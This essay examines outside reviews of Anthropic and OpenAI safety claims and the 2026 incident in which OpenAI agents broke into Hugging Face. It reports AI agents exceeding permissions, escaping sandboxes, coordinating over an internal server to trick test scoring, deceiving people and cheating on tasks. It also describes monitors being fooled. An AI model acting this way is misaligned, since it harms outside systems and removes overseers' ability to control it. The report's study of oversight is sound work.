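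All eight were objections to Anthropic's claims or reasoning, so Anthropic could answer them without changing anything it did to Claude. Making a claim testable is still useful, because evidence can later show it to be false, which is rarely possible with a vague claim. But the shorter list of issues doesn't measure how much safer Opus 4.6 had become between February and March.

Most of the six significant issues that remained would have taken new experiments to resolve. METR worried most about Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether a model has harmful goals. Many of these tests were artificial scenarios, and Opus 4.6 might have recognised them and changed its behaviour. METR had seen misbehaviour that the assessment did not catch. While measuring the length of task the models could handle, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5,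 though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR thought the assessment might have missed worse behaviour as well, though it did not take the cheating as proof of a hidden plan.

METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment. METR still accepted the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it was more confident in this because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

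Anthropic's 2025 report listed conditions that would have to hold for its conclusions to cover later models. One was that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own. METR also noticed that the 2026 report omitted this condition, and wanted it restored. The omission remained on the list of significant issues after the revision, although adding a sentence would have resolved it, so the effort required can't explain why Anthropic left it out. Perhaps Anthropic disagreed. A written reply to each of METR's points would have made this clear.

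METR (2026) published both versions of its review on 12 March and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revised one. The version of the review with the shorter list of issues therefore described a report that the public could not yet read.

### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026 METR published its review of another argument, which Anthropic had made in a section of its February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic was concerned that a model able to automate research could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or cause catastrophic harm if it had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 because it thought the model was far from able to do such research without people.

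Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work on their own that the tests could no longer show its limits. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

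Anthropic then messaged the five who had given the higher answers, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this was inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR had missed the error in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It learned of the error only because Anthropic gave it more information for the later review.

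One miscounted reply makes little difference. A more serious problem was that the lowest answer covered any chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, each would have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result that was compatible with a very worrying model. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

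METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. In the first line, Anthropic told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, a level that calls for stricter safeguards, and its heading for the key table mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with those who gave higher answers, which could have had the same effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR, which had run experiments on the question with software developers, also doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI helps their work.

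METR's other main objection would have remained even with a larger sample and better wording. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could still speed up progress dramatically if it did all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic's own policy already counted a doubling of the pace of AI progress as crossing its threshold. The company monitored the pace of progress and shared some of the results with METR, but its argument depended on ruling out full automation.

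METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) explained that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field persuaded it. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence, because a model that could replace researchers would be extremely valuable and its users would probably have talked about it. But this evidence exists only after a model has been on sale for some time, so Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release Opus 4.6 and will not have it when deciding whether to release the next model.

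Anthropic published a risk assessment of its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, before METR's review came out in May. METR stated in the review that its conclusions did not apply to that model. METR's criticism of the survey was still useful, since Anthropic could use a better survey for any model, but its agreement that the risk was very low covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

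It is unclear whether Anthropic published the corrections that METR expected. METR expected the report to state clearly that one employee had not directly answered the question, and to add the word "modest" before the improvements that the survey asked about. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that assumed both changes, and it advised readers to use the first. The entries up to 26 May in Anthropic's public log of policy changes do not mention a corrected February report. That is weak evidence that there was none, because the log is mainly about the policy and Anthropic could have replaced the report without adding an entry. Anthropic did make other corrections visibly, adding a dated list of clarifications to the front of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview three days after publishing it.

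### Changes in what Anthropic does

METR's reviews also contain recommendations that require more than editing a document, and the table covers the main ones. Anthropic may still have acted on those marked "Unclear".

| Recommendation | First made | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Record more incidents and share them with reviewers | October 2025 | Partly done: Anthropic described several in August 2026 |
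| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on reasoning | October 2025 | Partly done: Anthropic proposed steps for later models |
| Test whether models recognise evaluations | October 2025 | Raised again in March 2026, then unclear |
| Develop tests that show the limits of stronger models | October 2025 | Raised again in March 2026, then unclear |
| Monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, up from 10% | March 2026 | Unclear: some use of AI agents was still unmonitored in August |
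| Redesign the staff survey | May 2026 | Unclear |

The best evidence of progress is in how Anthropic investigates incidents. In October 2025 METR told Anthropic that its claims to have found nothing worrying would be more convincing if it searched harder and kept records. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows a good deal of such searching and record-keeping. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one case from the report. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

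A reader can judge a search like that much better than a bare statement that nothing went wrong. But the search concerned misuse by people, and METR's advice was about sabotage by models. Anthropic privately shared some details relevant to sabotage with METR in March, such as how Opus 4.6 tended to acquire API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service.

The evidence on monitoring is less encouraging. In March METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, a tool Claude uses to write and run software, from 10% of use to nearly all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of the same name, says that monitoring still did not cover all use of AI agents. The cyber incidents that had led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models all took place where the company sampled only 0.2% of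 activity. More monitoring might not have prevented them, since someone has to notice an alert and act on it in time. But the incidents support METR's view that sampling a small share of activity gives limited assurance.

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), Anthropic and a METR researcher working inside the company also tested some of Anthropic's safeguards by trying to defeat them. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses they found. However, part of this work began before METR publicly recommended such tests in March.

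Some of the largest changes of 2026 do not trace back to the three reviews. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into more strongly isolated systems, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and built a classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour, to monitor those environments. In its reviews, METR had not asked for better isolation or a pause, and the cyber incidents are a likelier cause. Anthropic did design the classifier so that training would not teach a model to evade it, a risk close to one METR had warned about in October 2025. METR may have influenced that design, or Anthropic's own researchers may simply have shared the concern.

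Anthropic revised the text of its risk reports faster than it changed its practices. METR dealt directly with the people responsible for the reports, which helps explain the fast revisions. But the changes to practice were also much harder, so the lack of a person responsible for them doesn't explain the difference very well. Nobody has a reliable way to establish how a model would behave if it did not suspect a test, and less than five months passed between METR's first and second requests for such work. A slow response is therefore weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic took the request.

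The survey is a better test of whether the reviews lead to action. Adding an answer option for chances below 1% takes almost no effort and no scientific breakthrough, and whoever writes the questions can do it. If Anthropic relies on another staff survey with the same answer options, it won't be because changing them was too difficult.

METR's later reviews also lack a list of past recommendations with the status of each, which GAO provides. Readers can compare the reviews to see which objections recur, but a recommendation that METR did not repeat may have been carried out, become irrelevant or been forgotten. For example, METR suggested in October that Anthropic filter discussions of scheming out of its training data, but did not mention this in its recommendations in March or May.

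### What METR took on trust

Anthropic gave METR nonpublic documents under a nondisclosure agreement and checked each review for confidential information before publication. METR reported no changes in October or May. In March, it reworded its description of one minor issue at Anthropic's request, to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's.

Anthropic could also veto publication of the March and May reviews. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. The veto may have made METR word its reviews more carefully, but a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish the May review, which found the evidence inadequate.

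A bigger limitation is that METR had to take much of what Anthropic said on trust. In October it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4. To catch false statements, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence that there were none.

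In March METR withdrew two objections, and downgraded another from significant to minor, because of explanations that Anthropic gave privately and did not include in the risk report. The downgraded objection concerned whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan the tasks. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but that a basic human check found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of an explanation that METR itself had to take on trust.

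Anthropic's private correspondence with METR could also count against the company. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. METR published both reactions, revealing a flaw that Anthropic had volunteered only in private.

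METR can check Claude's abilities independently by running its own tests on the released model, which is how it found the cheating. The back-checks in Gujarat provided a similar check on pollution. METR can't independently check what happened during training or how well monitoring works inside the company unless Anthropic gives it access. These are also the areas where it most often relied on what Anthropic told it.

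### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, says that the company will work towards having outsiders review its risk reports regularly and publicly. It commits Anthropic to a full review only when two conditions are met.

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic has concluded could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or is probably bringing about a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.
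- Anthropic has redacted so much that outside safety researchers could not meaningfully judge from the public version whether they agree with it.

This rule would not have required any of METR's three reviews, because Anthropic had concluded that its models fell short of the threshold. The first condition is also awkward because it makes mandatory outside review depend on the kind of conclusion METR criticized in May, when it said Anthropic had too little evidence to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

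Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, has also been able to require an outside review of any risk report, though the review may be private. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report, and thought it should next time. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in that report without changing its conclusions.

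When a full review happens, its terms are better than those METR worked under. The Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for income. It sees everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. It may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review, so Anthropic has no general veto over publication.

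Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days of sending the report. METR published its review of the first report 69 days after receiving the draft, and spent 52 days on the third before it had versions ready for Anthropic to check. A deadline would make a review more likely to still apply to the company's newest model, but 30 days leaves little time for follow-up questions like the one that revealed the training pressure.

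Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk but, unlike the EU's rules for large online platforms, does not require a reply to those recommendations. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive any available outside feedback before they approve a risk report. The policy does not say that either must assign a recommendation to anyone or set a date for it. Anthropic must describe notable changes to its safeguards in the next risk report, which could reveal that it followed a recommendation, but one it never took up would not appear there. About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outsider to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover the substance of its decisions, so Anthropic could pass without having acted on any of a reviewer's recommendations.

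## OpenAI and outside advice before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

METR has also advised OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, it was one of three outside reviewers of the safety tests for gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release openly. OpenAI adopted about half of the reviewers' recommendations. In early 2026, METR assessed OpenAI and three other developers and wrote each a private report. That July, during an OpenAI test, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI has since promised many changes, but most of the evidence that it has made them comes from the company itself.

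### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Because anyone can retrain an open model, OpenAI had first tested the worst case by retraining gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained model did worse overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level of dangerous ability at which its voluntary safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

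OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review this method before it finished the work. They read an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. OpenAI required each recommendation to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or add new ones, and be feasible within 14 business days, according to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

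The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's figures, including those in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The last row comes from METR's figures.

| | Recommendations | Adopted | High-urgency | High-urgency adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers, OpenAI's count | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR alone, OpenAI's count | 17 | 9 | not given | not given |
| METR alone, METR's count | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5, and 1 partly |

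The two counts of METR's recommendations probably differ because of one item. METR had asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented, since it had clarified its criteria and explained why it used a particular biology test. METR counts it as partly addressed because OpenAI had not published which expert scores a model would have to beat. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. GAO, which gives no credit for half-finished work, would have sided with METR. (The high-urgency figures don't quite fit together either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made five, yet subtracting METR's six high-urgency items from OpenAI's 12 leaves six. OpenAI may have labelled or divided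 some items differently.)

The criteria mattered because a single test might decide the classification. The earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR therefore asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated models' performance, then reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors, as METR had suggested, and built a similar test from procedures that were not available online. These recommendations led OpenAI to do new training and measurements, whereas Anthropic answered many of METR's objections to its risk reports by rewriting the text. The retrained gpt-oss still scored below the experts on both tests, and OpenAI released it.

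OpenAI gave public reasons for declining three high-urgency recommendations.

- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
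- The third was a comparison that would show how far an open model could fill in for closed models when they refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions it used, so the comparison would show little.

These are proper reasons that an expert could argue with. The second is the least satisfying, because a reviewer's doubts about the criteria are hard to settle in two weeks before a launch and OpenAI did not say when it would return to them. OpenAI also told METR why it had declined other recommendations, but the model card covers only these three.

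METR, an outside organization, read the published paper to check what OpenAI had done, but did not rerun the experiments. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Its discussion of the criteria for High, on which it and OpenAI disagreed, originally compared the final paper with an earlier draft. METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions had not changed.

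Unlike the campsite warnings at Mount Maunganui, the review's recommendations had clear owners and a deadline. They went to the researchers running the tests and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior safety staff, and everyone was working towards a launch date. But OpenAI had ruled out anything that would take longer than 14 business days, so it probably acted as much because the recommendations were easy to carry out as because they had clear owners. Even with that limit, OpenAI adopted only half of them.

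### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's next assessment was much broader. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May.

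Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored them. METR also ran its own tests, then wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could disclose, and wrote the public report. Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, this assessment covered whole companies, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing anything.

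METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a serious effort by the company to shut it down. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the task or appear to. They exceeded their permissions by, for example, breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and exploiting software flaws to reach the internet. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher working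 inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, although monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught this almost at once.

The terms were better for METR than in its earlier reviews, since no company could veto the public report. But each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so a fifth company could have started the process and left because it disliked its private report. METR also let companies redact or anonymise details about themselves, and mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

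METR also disclosed that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they make it harder to press a specific company to fix a weakness, because readers can't always tell which company has it.

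There is little public evidence of what the companies did in response. The private reports may contain detailed advice, but METR's public summary does not list recommendations to each company or any replies. Anthropic's fixes after the METR researcher's tests are weak evidence of a response to the report, because an Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, which would be a good time to record what each company had changed since the first.

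### Warning signs before the intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It also ran cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They left messages for one another there and used it to reach outside websites.

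OpenAI published a detailed timeline in its technical report of 26 August. The table gives the main points at which its staff noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of the message board |
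| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cyber test whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server | They took it offline and closed known weaknesses; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's agents the next day |

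The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's three earlier opportunities came about six weeks, two weeks, and six days before the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

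OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", which comes much closer to admitting a mistake.

*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone of Bloomberg, reported that the company knew in late May that its models were using a software flaw to get online. A team at OpenAI knew, but the people who could order a change may not have. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although one team had seen an agent use it in May and responders had identified it again in June. This closely resembles Turner's account of disasters, as does the warning about the hill near Oso.

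Part of the trouble was that the problem called for expertise in both security and model behaviour. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as models resorting to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. The responders of 5 July also treated what they found as a security fault, and they seem to have handled it competently. They removed the shared password, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control and reported it to the server's maker. These steps did not make the agents less inclined to look for another way out, and they found one almost immediately. If a specialist in model behaviour had been responsible for asking why the agents were doing this, the tests might have stayed off for longer.

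Lack of ownership is a weaker explanation for the decision of 27 June, because somebody did have the job of responding. An alert went off, responders investigated, and on-call staff considered stopping the test and advised against it. They seem to have judged the behaviour tolerable, much as NASA's engineers did with damage that the shuttle had survived before. Models often cheat on tests in minor ways, such as looking up an answer, and developers are used to it. It would help to know what the on-call staff thought was happening and whether stopping the test would have delayed other work.

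The tests encouraged persistence. In the cyber test that drove the intrusion, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them all would have made the test less useful for measuring progress, but OpenAI could have taught the agents to stop safely when they were stuck. It says it is now doing so.

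Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Whether METR's report could have prevented it

METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* a week before OpenAI's team saw the forbidden internet access, and 53 days before the break-in began. The report described agents escaping from sandboxes and warned that monitoring was uneven. The public evidence doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI ignored a warning that would have prevented the break-in. A company can't tell from a general warning about overreaching agents which server to isolate or which test to stop.

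The most important evidence would be METR's private report to OpenAI. If the report pointed out that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during cyber tests, or that those tests were poorly isolated, it identified the right problem. OpenAI's reply would show whether the company accepted the point and assigned someone to fix it. Investigators would then have to establish that OpenAI could have made the change by early July, and that the change would have stopped the agents or alerted someone in time.

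OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its training and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the intrusion. By 26 August, 37 days after it linked its agents to the break-in, it required such monitoring for all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. That suggests 53 days might have been enough time to make this change, although companies move faster after a disaster than after a report.

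OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI says that, while investigating the incident, it improved the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. If the version it tested on the incident included those improvements, the result is unsurprising. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen.

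Even a perfect monitor would only have produced another alert. Staff received an alert on 27 June, correctly traced it to the cyber test and let the test continue. METR's advice would have prevented the intrusion only if the people who received the new alert had decided differently.

The intrusion is also an imperfect test of METR's forecast. METR had examined agents in February and March, and expected later ones to be more capable. OpenAI had started the July tests itself, so the agents had permission to run, though not to do what they did. For several days OpenAI's staff didn't realise how far the agents had gone, but the agents still don't fit neatly into METR's definition of a rogue deployment.

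### What the outside investigators covered

After the intrusion, CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped OpenAI check its account of what the agents had done on its own network and on other companies' systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, looked at why the agents had behaved as they did. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its review would have outside advisers and oversight from its board's safety committee, and named the three organisations on 29 July.

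*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the METR and Redwood findings and was published on the same day as OpenAI's report. The three investigators had worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in their report.

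Their report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week, and some worked together for days on ways to trick the test's scoring. On either set of dates, the investigation left out the late-May observation and the week from 13 to 19 July, when agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

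The choice of subject mattered more than the dates. The investigators were there to understand the agents' behaviour, not why people at OpenAI failed to act on the warning signs. OpenAI kept that question for itself, writing that it was separately continuing to review how it responds to such incidents. At BP, by contrast, the Baker panel was asked to examine the company's own management and safety culture. An outsider with a similar task at OpenAI could have interviewed the team that noticed the problem in May and the on-call staff who let the test continue in June.

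One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. That is a high standard, since the board has permanent staff and legal powers and often takes a year or more to complete a report. The short investigation was faster, giving the public an outside account within about five weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

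METR thinks developers should allow more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR believes these investigations should cover. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on and whether the agents tried to deceive people. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could supply the basic facts sooner. Judging the planned fixes would be especially useful here because OpenAI published a long list of them.

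### OpenAI's promises and what followed

OpenAI's August plan has four parts: more secure research systems, wider monitoring, better model training and a clearer process for responding to incidents. The plan is mostly OpenAI's own. The company said that METR and Redwood's work had informed its analysis, but it did not identify which measures came from outsiders. Checking whether OpenAI carries out the plan therefore tests whether it keeps its word after an incident, and only indirectly whether it takes outside advice.

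The technical report makes it hard to judge how much OpenAI has finished. Many of its lists are headed "Changes made", but the items often describe work in progress. For example, OpenAI "is developing" a tool to halt tests quickly across the company, and additional sensors "are being deployed".

The table follows the commitments that are easiest to check. OpenAI may have carried out those marked "Unclear".

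| Commitment | State on 26 August 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the reasoning of stronger models in all training and tests that use tools | Required, with coverage still growing | OpenAI said in November that it monitored all internal uses involving tools |
| Pause the activity if nobody can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Expected of staff who receive the alert | Unclear |
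| Keep high-risk work off the internet | Partly in place | An agent in a training run got past network restrictions on 20 September |
| Build a tool to halt tests across the company | In development | Unclear |
| Set clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who can stop a run | In development | Unclear, though OpenAI reacted more strongly in September |
| Hold the largest planned training run until there is more evidence of safety | On hold | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |

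The commitments on incident response most directly address what went wrong in May and June. OpenAI promised "clear visibility and ownership" of safety, security and alignment concerns (alignment being whether a model does what its developers intend). It also promised to specify which teams must take part and who decides whether to stop a run or approve a restart. OpenAI's own diagnosis was thus partly that nobody had clear ownership of this kind of problem. The 30-minute rule addresses the other part, the judgement that a test could safely continue. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to continue a test, at least after the most severe alerts, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop it.

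OpenAI also slowed some of its work. It says that immediately after the incident it stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was to wait while OpenAI used smaller runs to assess how its models behaved and check its safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August, two days after OpenAI had described it as still on hold. OpenAI may well have gathered enough evidence by then, since the smaller runs had been going on for some time, but it both set the condition for restarting and decided when it had met that condition.

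The new controls failed at least once within a month. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models and resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. AP instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

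The escape suggests that OpenAI did not keep its promise to isolate such work, although in August it had described much of that work as unfinished, and it is unclear whether this run fell into the high-risk category. OpenAI's reaction is more encouraging. In early July, the tests were running again two days after responders found that agents had taken control of a server, but in September OpenAI halted nearly all comparable work on its strongest models, a considerable sacrifice. By then it was also under far more public scrutiny, so the new escalation rules may not explain the change.

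OpenAI published its latest account of progress, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company said it now monitored its models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. If this is accurate, OpenAI has kept its most important promise on monitoring and gone beyond it, since in August it had required monitoring of ordinary internal use only for its most powerful class of models.

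This is still the company's description of its own work. OpenAI said in August that its Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board were overseeing the fixes. The advisory group consists of OpenAI staff, and the board committee, though more independent of management, belongs to the organisation whose promises it is checking. Embedded assessors, whom OpenAI has since agreed to admit, could find out much more by asking for a list of every test that ran in a given week and checking how many had a monitor attached. They could also check how long the activity behind each of that week's severe alerts continued after the first page went out.

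## Who must answer an AI audit under the agreements and laws of 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies promised the White House they would have independent audits. Laws in the European Union and some American states add their own duties. These arrangements mostly cover who may examine a developer and are much vaguer about who must act on the findings, so a company can be required to have an audit without being required to do what the auditor recommends.

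The table asks the same five questions of each arrangement. Where it has "none reported", a private contract may still contain such a duty.

| Arrangement | Who receives the findings | Who must reply | By when | Is the reply public? | If nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Not settled | None reported | None reported | None reported | No penalty reported |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | OpenAI, then the public after redactions | None reported | None reported | None reported | No penalty reported |
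| White House accord | A committee of each company's board | No written reply, but the committee must ensure that problems are fixed | "Promptly" | Not required | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office | The developer, if the European Commission requests measures | No fixed deadline | Not required | A fine, or limits on the model |
| California's SB 53 | No set recipient | Nobody | No deadline | Not required | A fine if the developer breaks its own published framework |

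Large online platforms in the EU must answer each of their auditors' recommendations within a month and then publish the answer. None of these five arrangements appears to include an equivalent requirement.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to embed outside evaluators in the company. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. They are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments.

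Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still open. There were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report findings, and Anthropic said it remained responsible for the safety of its models. So it is unclear who would have to decide what to do if Accenture's staff discovered that nobody was monitoring a risky tool. Anthropic could easily tell its Responsible Scaling Officer to answer each finding and ask the Long-Term Benefit Trust to check the answers.

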